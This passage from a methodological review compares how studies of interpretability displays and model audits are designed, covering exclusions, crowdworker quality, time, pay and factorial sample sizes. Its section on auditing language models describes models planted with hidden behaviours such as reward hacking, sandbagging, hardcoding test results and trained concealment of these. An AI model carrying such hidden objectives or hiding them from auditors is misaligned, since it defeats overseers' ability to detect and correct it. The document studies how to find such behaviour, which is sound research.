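Suppose that a dense display and a compact one work equally well. Each is tested on 50 careful people, who find the flaw 70% of the time, and 50 hasty people, who find it 20% of the time, so both groups would average 45%. The dense display wears out the hasty people, and 40 of them quit or fail a check, compared with 10 in the compact group. Among those who remain, the dense group averages 62% and the compact group 48%, a 14-point difference caused entirely by the exclusions. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if a time limit removes the careful readers of the dense display, who are the slowest.

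The study by Sixt and colleagues shows how uneven exclusions can be. After people had finished, two annotators read their written justifications and removed 48 of the 240 for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The last column of the table is a hypothetical calculation of what each group would have averaged if the people removed had scored 50%, the same as guessing:

| Display | Removed, out of 80 | Average of those kept | Average with the others at 50% |
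|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 18 | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Sorted grid | 9 | 80.8% | 77.3% |
| Concepts | 21 | 32.2% | 36.9% |

Exclusions this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. After the adjustment, the gap between the grid and the concepts is still 40 points, so no plausible treatment of the exclusions would remove it. The adjustment does remove the counterfactuals' small lead over the grid, which fits the researchers' conclusion that they could not distinguish those two.

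Before these exclusions, Sixt and colleagues had already removed and replaced 145 people for reasons such as skipping a video, failing a comprehension test twice or running out of time. One of the tutorial videos taught people how to use their assigned display, so some of these removals may also have depended on the display. Replacing people brought each group back to 80 but did not restore its original mix of people.

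Researchers can avoid much of this bias by screening everyone before assigning them to a display. Medical researchers handle the rest by analysing all patients in the group they were first assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug. A display study could do the same and count people who quit as not having found the flaw. The groups would stay comparable, but they would still include people who guessed, so the score would reflect how many people read the display as well as how well it informed those who did. Researchers could also publish the scores with and without exclusions, and the number excluded from each group, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the exclusions.

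### Buying several ratings of the same picture

Researchers can also accept that some answers will be careless and collect several for each question. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Top Activations*, which compared five methods that write short descriptions of single neurons in image classifiers. Each task showed Mechanical Turk workers a description, such as "ground beetle", and 15 pictures, and the workers ticked the pictures that matched. A good description matches the pictures that activate the neuron and no others, so the researchers calculated the correlation between the ticks and the neuron's activity. They planted no flaw, and the workers never judged the classifiers.

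Workers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) earned $0.05 a task. Oikarinen and colleagues found in their own testing that a task takes about 15 seconds, or one second a picture, which makes the pay $12 an hour. In an earlier version of the paper, the instructions told workers who didn't know what a ground beetle was to look it up. Spending 15 seconds on that would have halved their hourly pay for that task. The researchers accept that a crowdsourced comparison might favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge.

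Workers had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Even so, about 23% of their answers disagreed with the known labels in a test with ten neurons, 600 pictures per neuron and nine workers per picture. The earlier version's estimate of this error rate, based on five neurons, was 13%.

Errors on this scale are most harmful when a concept is rare. If 50 pictures out of 50,000 show ground beetles and workers are wrong 23% of the time, they will tick about 38 of the real beetles and 11,500 other pictures. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the most informative pictures. This reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13.

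To combine the answers, they used Bayes' rule, which updates a starting estimate as evidence comes in. Let β be the estimated chance, before anyone answers, that the picture shows the concept, and η the workers' error rate. If a out of m workers tick the picture, the chance that it shows the concept is

β(1 − η)^a η^(m−a) / [β(1 − η)^a η^(m−a) + (1 − β)η^a (1 − η)^(m−a)].

If workers have an error rate (η) of 23% and a picture has a 5% starting chance (β) of showing the concept, that chance rises to only 15% when two of three workers tick the picture, and to 66% when all three do. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. If SigLIP had put the starting chance at 60%, two ticks out of three would raise it to 83%.

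According to Oikarinen and colleagues, combining ratings with Bayes' rule cuts the number of ratings needed per picture to about a third. They chose to use three workers for each of 180 pictures, which cost $2.16 per description including fees. But much of the saving seems to come from SigLIP, since in the earlier version, Bayes' rule with the same starting chance for every picture did only about as well as a majority vote.

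Using SigLIP's estimates may also favour the winning method, Linear Explanations, which builds its descriptions from SigLIP's labels. It came first whichever way the researchers combined the ratings. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect, another of the five methods, was statistically significant on both classifiers with SigLIP's estimates but on neither with a uniform starting chance, when the p-value on one classifier was 0.43. On that classifier, another method, MAIA, moved from last place to third when the researchers switched from a majority vote to SigLIP's estimates.

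The formula assumes that workers make their errors independently. If they do, a majority vote among three workers is wrong 13% of the time, and among nine, 3.5%. But satisficing often leads people to the same wrong answer. If everyone ticks every beetle because they don't know what makes one a ground beetle, asking nine workers instead of three won't help.

Low agreement between workers also suggests that many answers were poor. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 in the test and between 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study. It was 0.77 when three of the researchers rated pictures for the ten test neurons. Some of the disagreement in the main study came from the descriptions, since MAIA sometimes produced phrases such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody could match to a picture.

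This method can't be applied directly to an audit with a planted mechanism. Oikarinen and colleagues combined ratings because they didn't know what was in each picture, whereas researchers who plant a flaw already know the answer and want to measure how often people find it. Pooling auditors' answers would show only whether the group finds it. In the invented example, "fork" could be the most common answer in both groups, because random guesses spread evenly over the eight options. The pooled answer would then be right with either display, which would hide the effect of format.

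### Answers written by language models

A worker can also save effort by asking a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a task that involved summarizing text. Chatbots are good at summarizing, and Xu and Malkin point out that such tasks are not typical of survey research.

Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. Using signs such as pasted text, they found that under 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, the threshold Oikarinen and colleagues used, so requiring a high approval rate does little to exclude people who use language models. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but many published comparisons of explanations rely on its workers.

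The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times when those workers were doing studies. The data covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of the submissions. The 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

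The 1% figure could be too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because most of them also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't have. It is also an average over many kinds of study, and workers used ChatGPT more often in studies that took longer and paid more, as an hour-long audit would.

Chatbot use at a rate of 1% hardly matters to a comparison of displays, because a group's score would rise by only one point even if every assisted answer had changed from wrong to right. If most participants use a chatbot, as on Mechanical Turk in 2025, the study may largely measure how well the chatbot can answer from each display. Workers can paste a one-line summary into a chat window more easily than an interactive tool, but they have more reason to want help with the tool, so it isn't clear which score would change more. The direction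 of the effect also differs between simulations cited by Sehgal and colleagues. In one, assistance with 10% of answers shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, while in another, assistance with 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that anyone had, but use on Prolific was already so low that this could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models, but the quality of the answers fell. Ordinary attention checks are little help against chatbot use, because chatbots answer them at least as well as people do.

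Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a detector introduced in May 2025 that looks for more than 15 kinds of behaviour, including pasting and switching tabs. The company reports that 98.7% of the answers the detector flagged in testing involved AI, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use is. If 10 submissions in 1,000 involve AI and the detector catches them all, it will also flag about 6 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged submissions will be honest. Excluding these could bias a comparison between displays if one display makes people switch tabs more often.

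The detector also covers only written answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and many audit studies ask people to name the flaw in this way. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

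Since 2025, researchers have also worried about AI agents that complete whole surveys without a person. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents imitating a particular person. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection.

Estimates of how many such agents take part vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In *AI agent debate*, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes what appears to be the same study and names Mechanical Turk as the company with the high rate. He adds that the flagged responses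 looked more like scripted bots than language models. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6–41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and some of those who failed may have been inattentive people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room.

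### How good a screened sample can be

Well-screened crowdworkers can be as attentive as the students who take part in many laboratory studies. In 2023, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer compared participants from Prolific, Mechanical Turk, two other commercial services and a university's student pool, and found that people from Prolific passed attention checks more often than the students. Sehgal and colleagues cite this comparison when they describe Prolific as one of the highest-quality platforms. They also cite Hauser and colleagues' work on a vetted group of Mechanical Turk workers as evidence that screening workers on their record across many studies improves the data. In Sehgal and colleagues' own sample, excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have reduced the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*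 suggests that differences in participant quality between platforms may be a bigger threat than AI agents.

Sixt and colleagues also provide some evidence that crowdworkers can be skilled at finding flaws, not just attentive. Their participants had an academic degree and an approval rate of at least 90%, and watched three short training videos. All 62 people left in the counterfactual group recognised that the network relied on the position of the legs, and most found the much weaker colour bias. The researchers screened heavily, keeping 192 of the 385 people who started or finished the main study.

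## Short surveys compared with investigations lasting days

Studies of planted flaws include short online surveys and longer investigations by experts or AI agents. Both kinds have used the image classifier with the fork flaw, so it is a natural starting point for comparing them.

### Ten images and eight options

Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers of three kinds in that network. Four are stickers pasted onto a picture, such as a smiley face. Four are styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which makes the network label a picture redrawn in it as "ice cream". Four are ordinary objects that happen to appear in a photograph, such as a fork. Half of the stickers and styles work on only one class of picture. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan.

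To help people find the triggers, the researchers tested nine methods for producing images that push the network towards the wrong label, none of which needs a photograph containing the trigger. One of the best adjusts the settings of an image generator until a patch of its output, pasted into other pictures, makes the network label them "cicada". Because people often find generated images hard to describe, a new method called SNAFUE searches about 265,000 real pictures for ones that the network represents similarly to the generated ones. The researchers made 100 images per flaw with each method and kept the ten that worked best.

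The study used ten surveys, one for each of nine methods and one that showed the output of all nine together. A different group of 100 people took each survey. Each survey had one question for each flaw and an attention check. The questions about flaws showed the images and asked which of eight options they resembled.

With the best single method, people identified the trigger 49% of the time, according to the report on a later competition, while random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, people recognised it in about 42% of cases. Three of the methods gave no convincing help, and no method worked for the styles.

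The survey that combined all nine methods had the highest average score, though its lead could be due to chance. Each question showed about 90 images instead of ten, for a total of about 1,080 over the twelve flaws. Workers in Oikarinen and colleagues' study spent one second per image, and at that pace, looking at all the images would take 18 minutes instead of two. Showing people nine times as much material did not lower their scores, which is evidence that dense displays can work in short surveys.

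One possible reason is that people don't need to compare these 90 images with one another. A single clear picture of a fork is enough, and they can ignore the noise around it. In the imaginary display of eighty "cicada" photographs, the auditor had to notice that forks recur. Density probably does more harm when the evidence is spread across the whole display.

Combining the methods in one survey may also have helped less than it could have. Different methods worked for different triggers, so someone who always picked out the most helpful images might have done clearly better than with any one method alone. Participants may have overlooked some of those images, or the best methods may have overlapped too much for the others to add anything.

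Irrelevant images can make people perform worse even when there are few of them. Casper and colleagues compared images of the output neuron for the wrong label with images of ten internal neurons that feed into it. Both displays had ten images, but people did worse with the internal neurons. The researchers suggest that the images of internal neurons often showed distracting features that had little to do with the trigger.

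The appendix on the surveys gives neither the pay nor the completion time, so we can't tell from the scores whether a bonus or a longer session would have helped. People did better and more consistently than CLIP, an AI model that matches images with text, on the same questions, which is some sign that they were trying. But more time doesn't help if the images leave out the trigger. When the researchers added the four stickers to the pictures that SNAFUE searches, it placed the right sticker in its top ten for only two of the four flaws.

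Casper and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format made some useless images look helpful, because people had to choose an answer and the noise happened to resemble the right one slightly more than the alternatives. They mention TABOR, a method whose images were essentially random noise, as a likely case.

Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem if everyone sees the same accidental resemblance. In the extreme case, all 100 people choose the same option on each question, so they provide no more information than one person would. A useless method would then have about an 18% chance of scoring at least 25% over twelve questions, which is twice the average score from guessing. If people guessed independently, a score that high would practically never occur.

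### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how other researchers did with the same network. One challenge again used crowdworkers. Entrants supplied ten images or captions for each of the twelve known triggers, and groups of 100 people answered the eight-option questions. Yun's team set a new record by improving one of the image-generator methods from the earlier study.

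The other challenge concerned four more objects that the organisers had planted as triggers and kept secret. Entrants could use any means to find them and gave their own answers instead of choosing from a list:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
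| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Fifteen of the twenty answers (75%) are right, and almost nobody would name these objects by luck. Compared with the 49% in the earlier surveys, this looks like strong evidence that experts with more time do better.

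However, much of the gap may come from differences in the triggers. The secret triggers were all objects, while a third of the survey triggers were styles, which no method helped people find. If crowdworkers scored 12.5% on the styles, they must have averaged about 67% on the other eight triggers to reach 49% overall. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers that to about 63%. The entrants' 75% comes from only twenty answers, so the remaining 12-point difference could easily be chance.

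The entrants also had information that the crowdworkers lacked. They could practise on the twelve known triggers and check their method against the right answers. Both entries that found all four secret triggers also compared the network with a clean one.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, takes a list of words and estimates how much each concept affects the network's score for a given label. It then ranks the concepts by how much more they affect the flawed network than a clean one. This removes concepts that any network would connect with the label, which helps avoid mistakes like one of Nguyen's. Nguyen guessed that boxing gloves make the network answer "punching bag", because the two naturally go together, but the actual cause is a potted plant.

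Working in a team doesn't explain who succeeded. Judging by the report's author list, Nicolson worked alone and Yun worked in a team of six, yet both entries found all four triggers. Nguyen also worked alone and found only one.

The best method for a short survey may not be the best for an investigation, but the evidence is very weak. SNAFUE was among the best methods in the 2023 surveys, but Nguyen used it in the competition and came last. That result is based on one person's answers on four triggers, and most of the rival methods were new.

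The competition report doesn't give the time limit or the prizes. Developing a new method and training an image generator take far longer than answering a survey, but the number of hours entrants spent is unknown. The five entries may also be unusually successful, because anyone who found nothing had little reason to enter.

### A half-hour session with training

Online studies can take longer than a quick survey. Sixt and colleagues planned to pay participants £4.50, plus £0.40 for each correct answer out of five. At the average accuracy of 67%, that comes to £5.84. If they paid as planned, the reported rate of £11.45 an hour implies a typical session of about 31 minutes. The three training videos, each under four minutes, took up less than 12 minutes of it.

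The participants needed less skill than the competition entrants because the questions specified what to consider. They had to decide whether colour was relevant, but they didn't have to think of colour themselves. With an extra day, they could have looked at the same 50 images more carefully, but they still couldn't have changed a picture to test an idea.

Sixt and colleagues tested the sorted grid twice, which gives an idea of how much scores vary between samples. The 43 people in a preliminary study averaged 73.4%, and the 71 people in the main study averaged 80.8%. This 7.4-point difference is twice the 3.7-point difference between the grid and the counterfactuals. On block shape, the two grid groups differed by nearly 19 points. The difference between a short study and a long one will also include this kind of variation, unless both draw participants from the same pool.

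Sixt and colleagues estimate that repeating their work would cost about £2,500, or £1,400 to compare just one display with the grid. Two-day sessions would cost many times as much per person, so researchers would probably recruit fewer people.

### Teams auditing language models

In an auditing game, the organisers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams try to find it without being told what it is. This is closer to professional work than a multiple-choice survey, because auditors can divide the work, follow up each other's ideas and choose their own experiments.

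*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two auditing games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways the developers didn't intend. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Teams couldn't reliably identify these models with black-box access, which lets auditors send prompts and read replies but not look inside the model. The summary doesn't include the size of the teams or the hours they worked.

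Games like these provide few results. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. If organisers gave one display to four teams and another display to four other teams, the difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if every team with one display succeeded and every team with the other failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that teams can't play the game again once they have learned the answer. To test the effect of doubling the time, the organisers need new teams or a new hidden behaviour.

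### AI agents with a fixed budget

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of the others. Sheshadri and colleagues used agents this way to test auditing tools on 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic.

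The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It had a budget of 25,000 tokens, somewhat under 20,000 English words. After using this up, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of audited model and tool, or 896 per tool.

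Three of the tools get a model to reveal information it might otherwise hide. Prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. User sampling makes it write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion has it continue plain text outside a conversation. The agent could run each tool on one prompt at a time or use a "scaffolded" version, in which another AI model wrote 20 or 100 prompts and returned all the results together.

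| Tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The three prompting tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The ordinary and scaffolded tools use the same techniques, but the scaffolded versions did 17 to 23 points better, partly because agents often used the ordinary tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When prefilling, agents often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway.

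These agents weren't paid and don't get tired. They also couldn't stop at the first plausible answer, because the researchers kept prompting them to continue until the budget ran out. Low pay and fatigue therefore can't fully explain why auditors neglect a tool. An auditor may not realise how much the tool would help, which a demonstration might correct but a bonus might not.

The budget is an exact count of the text that the agent writes, but it excludes the text that its tools return. An agent with scaffolded text completion can receive 100 results, each up to 128 tokens long, without using any of its budget to read them. With the ordinary tool, it has to write every prompt itself, and 100 prompts of 100 tokens each would use 40% of the budget. Some of the scaffolded tools' advantage may therefore come from extra work outside the budget, not only from a better format.

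The agents are also a poor guide to how people would handle dense displays, because a person needs time and concentration to read each page, while the agents could read as much as the tool returned. Even so, the summaries of 50 conversations lowered the agents' average score.

The summaries came from Petri, a program that tests models by holding long conversations with them. Most of its default scenarios give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours involve sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

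But the summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents that had them found the model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that had only chat. With a model that withholds information to protect animals, agents with summaries succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. The summaries seem to have directed the agents' attention, which helped or hurt depending on the hidden behaviour. With a different set of behaviours, the summaries could have raised the average instead of lowering it by 4.6 points.

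Relevant evidence didn't always lead the agents to the right conclusion. One model grows increasingly cheerful during a conversation, and the summaries described exactly this, but agents interpreted it as a desire to please. Another model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. For that model, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competition problems, and the agents then asked general questions about coding and puzzles.

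The best tool also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Half of the models had learned it from invented documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits of the models trained on documents but, as its overall average implies, in only about 31% of audits of the others. When models had learned the behaviour from conversations and the stronger method was used to stop them confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

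That pattern suggests an explanation for the high score. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue plain text. The same tool might help an auditor much less if the flaw had a different origin.

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared reading a tool's output with carrying out an investigation. In the reading test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a set of outputs in a single prompt and immediately made ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test didn't improve the agents' results in full audits. Short surveys raise a similar concern, since a display can look good when people only have to read it but be less useful in an investigation. The reading tests and full audits aren't exactly comparable, because some of the reading tests used outputs from different prompts, and the agents in full audits could choose whether to use the tool.

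Sheshadri and colleagues report results for only one token budget, so we can't tell from them whether the tools' ranking would change with 5,000 or 500,000 tokens. Repeating runs at the same budget doesn't answer this either. With chat alone, agents found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. If that is the true rate, 16 new runs have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once, but they would produce 160 guesses with no indication of which was right. A single agent with the same total of 400,000 tokens could build on its earlier findings, but it could also use all its tokens pursuing a wrong idea.

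### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* varied the budget, though on a different task. It presents CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program for generating random numbers, apparently because the names of the program's two inputs misled it. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

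The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction task. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It had either no tool or one of three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third is a sparse autoencoder.

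None of the tools improved the predictions. The main test on Gemma used 1,294 proposed edits and allowed five tool calls for each, and the researchers also tried limits of two and ten. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that works than to one that doesn't. Across the three limits, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.003, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

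This looks like an accuracy curve that levels off at a low value rather than one that rises slowly. The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The tool that describes activations in words stated the cause explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. On short conversations, giving the predictor all of that tool's descriptions at once didn't help.

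Ten calls are still far fewer than an auditor could make in several days. The predictor also wasn't allowed to run the most useful experiment, editing the prompt and running the model again, because that would have given it the answer. CHIVE's own investigator could do this, and it typically ran 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour in the evaluation data. An auditor with that access would have little need to infer causes from activations.

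The three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, and the researchers suggest this is partly because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, a tool may detect that word when nothing in the prompt refers to it. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause may be an ordinary feature of the prompt, which wouldn't stand out. Studies that use only planted flaws, whether short or long, could therefore overrate tools that detect these traces.

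The researchers also checked whether people could have achieved some of the published successes without a tool. They took four cases in which the tool that describes activations had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. In every case, older Claude models given only a description of the behaviour included the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When an expert finds a flaw after days with a tool, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the expert would have guessed before using it.

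### What changes along with the time

The table compares four of the studies. The time varies between them, but so does nearly everything else:

| | Casper and colleagues, 2023 surveys | Sixt and colleagues | Competition, secret triggers | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not reported | About half an hour, by estimate | Not reported, but enough to develop methods | 25,000 tokens |
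| Skill | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers with degrees and brief training | People developing or applying interpretability methods | One small AI model |
| Pay | Not reported | £11.45 an hour on average, including bonuses | Not reported | None |
| Answer form | One of eight options | Relevant or irrelevant | One free answer per trigger | Ten free answers |
| Teamwork | None | None | One to six people | None |
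| Tools | Fixed images | Fixed images | Anything | Chat, usually with one extra tool |

The competition entrants in the long investigations had more skill and better tools than the crowdworkers in the surveys, but they had to answer a harder form of question. Someone who can't name an object from a blurry image may still pick it out of eight options. If the two groups had scored the same, the entrants would have shown more knowledge of the network.

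A higher score in a long investigation also doesn't show that the ranking of displays has changed. If an extra day raised every display's score by 20 points, the short survey would still have identified the best one. Researchers would need scores for the same displays in both settings to detect a change in ranking. The competition comes closest to this comparison because Nguyen used a method from the 2023 surveys, but the other entries used different methods.

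Time also interacts with skill and tools, so it may have no single effect to measure. These invented scores show the problem:

| | Ten minutes | Two days |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with ten fixed images | 40% | 42% |
| Experts with any tools they like | 10% | 75% |

Having two days instead of ten minutes adds only 2 points for the crowdworkers, because they soon learn all they can from ten images. It adds 65 points for the experts, who have barely loaded the network after ten minutes. Comparing crowdworkers at ten minutes with experts at two days gives a difference of 35 points, but neither group's gain from extra time can be calculated from that figure. The 2023 surveys resemble the top-left cell of this table and the secret-trigger challenge resembles the bottom-right, and neither study tested the other two combinations.

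## Study designs that separate format from time and pay

Researchers can find out whether a ranking of displays depends on session conditions by testing the same displays under every combination of those conditions. Statisticians call this a factorial design, and each combination is a cell. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) traces the design to farming experiments and to Ronald Fisher. Fisher promoted it partly because testing a treatment both with and without a second one is the only way to learn whether the second changes the effect of the first.

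### Crossing format with time and pay

The smallest full test has two formats, two time budgets and two rates of pay, which makes eight combinations. Researchers assign auditors to the combinations at random and give them all the same model. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), which concerns audits for racial discrimination, shows that a design of this size yields seven effects. Three are the average effects of format, time and pay, and the other four are interactions, which measure how much one factor's effect depends on the others.

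These invented scores show why the test needs all eight cells:

| Time and bonus | Compact summary | Exploratory tool | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, small bonus | 45% | 10% | Summary by 35 |
| 10 minutes, large bonus | 48% | 12% | Summary by 36 |
| 60 minutes, small bonus | 46% | 14% | Summary by 32 |
| 60 minutes, large bonus | 50% | 69% | Tool by 19 |

The tool gives better results only when auditors have both the time to learn it and a reason to use that time. A team would therefore wrongly conclude that time hardly matters if it varied the time but always paid the small bonus, or that pay hardly matters if it varied the bonus but always stopped at ten minutes.

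The ranking of formats depends on the session only if the format effect changes sign between sessions, not if it just shrinks. To show a sign change convincingly, researchers need a confidence interval entirely above zero in one session and one entirely below zero in the other.

To tell whether one format's lead over another depends on session length, researchers have to test the difference between its leads in the short and long sessions directly. A statistically significant lead of 12 points in the short session and a non-significant lead of 6 in the long one may differ only by chance. Researchers also need a flaw of suitable difficulty. If nearly everyone finds it within an hour, success rates will approach 100% in both formats, hiding any difference between them.

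### Experiments that come close

No published audit study seems to cross format with both time and pay. Comparisons of explanations often vary only the format. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), for example, varied only whether explanations were visual, rule-based or written.

A much older experiment on control-room displays did find a reversal. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, asked 20 students to identify which of four states a system was in from four readings. Half saw the readings as numbers, and half saw a polygon whose shape depended on them. After training, each person had 256 trials at each of three time limits, set at 100%, 50% and 25% of their own average time in the last part of training:

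| Time limit | Numbers | Polygon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of own pace | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |

The numbers led by 9 points at the longest limit and trailed by 15 at the shortest. The change in the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.04), but the test doesn't show that each lead was real on its own.

Because people read the polygon faster in training, they also had less time with it in the test. The order still reverses if we compare similar times in seconds. At about 1.8 seconds, people with numbers got 88% right and people with the polygon 81%. At about 0.9 seconds, the figures were 58% and 80%. The participants all earned $5 an hour, so we can't use the experiment to measure the effect of pay. Recognising a familiar pattern in a second is also very different from auditing a model.

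Benbasat and Dexter (1986), in *An Investigation of the Effectiveness of Color and Graphical Information Presentation*, compared tables, graphs and a combination of both under different time constraints. When time pressure was low, tables led to better decisions and graphs to faster ones. People performed best with the combined report, so a study that compares only two formats may miss a third that works better than either.

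In another series of experiments, pay depended on performance. *Time-pressure and Justification Requirement in Software Acquisition* (2014) describes the series as arguably the most systematic work on presentation formats under time pressure. The last paper in the series, *Decision making under time pressure with different information sources* (2006), compared written English, spoken English and an alternative language at different speeds and levels of complexity. How well people did with a given format, speed or level of complexity typically depended on the other two factors. The paper did not compare pay conditions.

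Among studies of AI explanations, Haduong and Smith's came closest to such a design. Their study of hotel reviews had one condition that penalized wrong answers and another that paid a bonus for correct answers only if they came within 30 seconds. People with the time limit hurried more than they needed to, averaging 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the other conditions. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But nobody faced the time limit and the penalty together, so the study has no equivalent of the second row in the invented table, where time is short and the bonus is large.

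### What the full test would cost

Suppose 45% of auditors find the flaw with one format and 55% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% two-sided test, a study needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 390 people per format, or 780 in total.

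Detecting a 10-point difference between two format effects takes many more people than detecting a single 10-point effect. Suppose people do 10 points better with the tool than with the other format in a long session, but equally well with both in a short one. The calculation includes the random error of four cells instead of two, so each cell needs about 780 people, or about 3,100 in all. Testing whether pay changes that difference by 10 points would take about 1,550 people in each of eight cells, or 12,400 in all.

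A true reversal is easier to detect because the change is larger. If each format leads by 10 points in one of the two sessions, the format effect changes by 20 points, and about 195 people per cell are enough to detect that change. Detecting each lead on its own with 80% probability still takes 390 people per cell, or 1,560 in all. Even then, the chance that both leads reach significance is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

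Samples this large are very expensive when sessions are long. If people in the two long cells of the 3,100-person, four-cell study each work 24 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, those cells alone cost 1,560 × 24 × $100, or about $3.7 million. Two ten-minute cells of the same size, at $12 an hour, would cost about $3,100 before fees.

Since short sessions are cheap, researchers could put more people in them. With 5,000 people in each short cell, the long cells would need only about 420 each, reducing the total cost to about $2.0 million. However many people are in the short cells, each long cell would still need at least about 390, because adding short sessions doesn't reduce the error in the long ones.

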